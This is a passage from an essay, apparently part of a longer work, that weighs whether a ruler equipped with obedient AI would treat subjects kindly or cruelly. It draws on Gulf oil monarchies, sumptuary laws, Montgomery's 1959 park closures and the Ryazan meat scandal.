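The oil monarchies of the Persian Gulf are the countries most like an AI economy, because their governments have gotten most of their revenue from oil and gas instead of from taxing what their citizens produce. Qatar's citizens pay no income tax, get free schooling and health care, and can usually find a well-paid government job. Political parties are illegal, and the emir makes the final decision on everything important. He is much richer than any ordinary citizen, and he seems able to enjoy his rank while they live comfortably.

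Only about one person in ten in Qatar is a citizen. Most of the others are migrant workers, who build the roads and clean the houses, and hardly any of them can become citizens. Until reforms that ended in 2020, many could not change jobs without their employer's permission. They are poor compared with citizens because employers want cheap labour and because every new citizen would be entitled to some of the oil money. A ruler with robots wouldn't need their labour, and a ruler of the whole world couldn't send unneeded workers home as Qatar can.

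Gulf rulers also give their subjects more when they fear being overthrown. In early 2011, as uprisings spread through the Arab world, the king of Saudi Arabia announced about $130 billion of spending on housing, jobs and wages. A ruler who could not be overthrown would not have needed to spend this money to stay in power.

A ruler can also take back what he gives. Kuwait has stripped tens of thousands of people of their citizenship since 2024. In 2017 the Saudi crown prince, Mohammed bin Salman, detained princes and businessmen in a luxury hotel on suspicion of corruption until many handed over part of their fortunes. The detainees were among the people closest to him in wealth and influence, while ordinary Saudis kept their benefits. A ruler who compared himself with his richest subjects would behave this way, but the crown prince may also have wanted the money or feared them as rivals.

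Bueno de Mesquita's theory predicts that natural wealth will tempt rulers to rely on fewer people, as Leopold and Mobutu did. Norway was a democracy long before it found oil, and oil has never made up most of its economy, so it is a weak counterexample, though optimists sometimes cite it because it became rich from oil and stayed democratic. The Gulf monarchies have an advantage over the Congo because they have a great deal of oil for very few citizens, so their rulers give up little by being generous. The same would be true of a ruler who had more galaxies than he needed.

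### Giving something up for rank

Rulers' desire for rank is easiest to see where they sacrificed something for it or banned something harmless. Governments in Europe and Japan once passed sumptuary laws, which dictated what people of each rank could wear. Elizabeth I of England reserved purple silk for the royal family, though the highest nobles could wear it in a few garments. Such laws did not make rich merchants any poorer, which suggests that elites could satisfy a wish to stand out by keeping a few goods to themselves. Even here the motives were mixed, because Elizabeth also complained that her subjects were wasting money on foreign luxuries.

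A harsher example is Montgomery, Alabama, which closed its public parks in 1959 rather than let Black and white residents share them, and kept them closed for about six years. White residents lost their parks too, and the city made no money from the closure. Here a real government made a choice very like Vladimir's. Many white residents wanted to avoid Black people altogether, which isn't the same as wanting to rank above them, but the two motives are hard to separate in a city that had spent decades telling white people they were better.

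### What obedient AI would take away

Herd thinks obedient AI would remove the practical reasons for cruelty, because a ruler with robots wouldn't need serfs or rubber collectors and wouldn't have to fear a revolt.

He would also make fewer terrible mistakes. In 1959 the party chief of the Ryazan region promised the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev that he would triple its meat production. The chief met the target by slaughtering so many animals that production collapsed. He killed himself the following year. An honest AI would have warned Khrushchev that the promise was absurd. Herd thinks that under dictators, mismanaged famines have killed at least ten times as many people as malice has.

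Slepnev replies that the practical reasons for restraint would also disappear. In his reading of history, subjects have usually been worse off where power was more absolute and less accountable. Some pessimists add that democracy exists mainly because governments needed skilled workers and soldiers.

They are both describing the same few needs and fears, which have made rulers treat people worse in some ways and better in others.

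| What the ruler needed or feared | How it harmed subjects | How it helped them |
|---|---|---|
| Labour and taxes | Forced labour in the Congo and Russia | Olson's ruler keeps order and leaves people enough to go on working |
| Revolt | Russia held back railways and schools | Saudi Arabia spent heavily on its citizens in 2011 |
| Foreign rivals | Kings taxed people to the limit for war and prestige | Russia freed its serfs after losing a war |

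Obedient AI would remove both the harm rulers do to extract what they need from their subjects and the help they give to win support. Which matters more depends on who the subjects are. The Congolese would have been far better off if Leopold had never needed rubber, but the Belgians might have been worse off if he had never needed voters.

Sen's explanation of famine partly supports both sides. An honest AI could find every hungry person on Earth, which no newspaper can do. But it would not give the ruler the reason to care about them that elections give politicians.

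Slepnev's hardest example is the Native Americans. The early United States didn't need their labour, and it killed them or drove them off their land. Herd answers that settlers wanted the land, while a ruler who owned galaxies wouldn't need to take anyone's. This is a good answer for the stars but a weaker one for the Earth, since there is only one. A ruler who wanted the planet for himself might find ten billion people in the way. He could afford to move them somewhere pleasant, but the United States promised many of the people it moved that they could keep their new land, and later took much of that too.

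These rulers all wanted things besides rank, so their cases can't show what a person does when rank is the only thing left to want. A nobleman who needed his serfs' labour would have run his estate in much the same way whether or not he also enjoyed looking down on them, so we can't tell from the estate whether he did. The cases are evidence that a ruler who cares about rank can tolerate prosperous subjects, but those subjects were all useful to somebody above them: mill owners paid taxes, the Sheremetevs' rich serfs paid fees, and Gulf citizens give their monarchs loyalty. We don't know whether those at the top would have been as tolerant of people who were no use to them.

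No ruler has been truly safe, either. Leopold came close to absolute power in the Congo, but he was short of money and lost the colony when enough people in Europe turned against him. Alexander II freed more than 20 million serfs, partly to avoid a revolt from below, and revolutionaries killed him with a bomb twenty years later.
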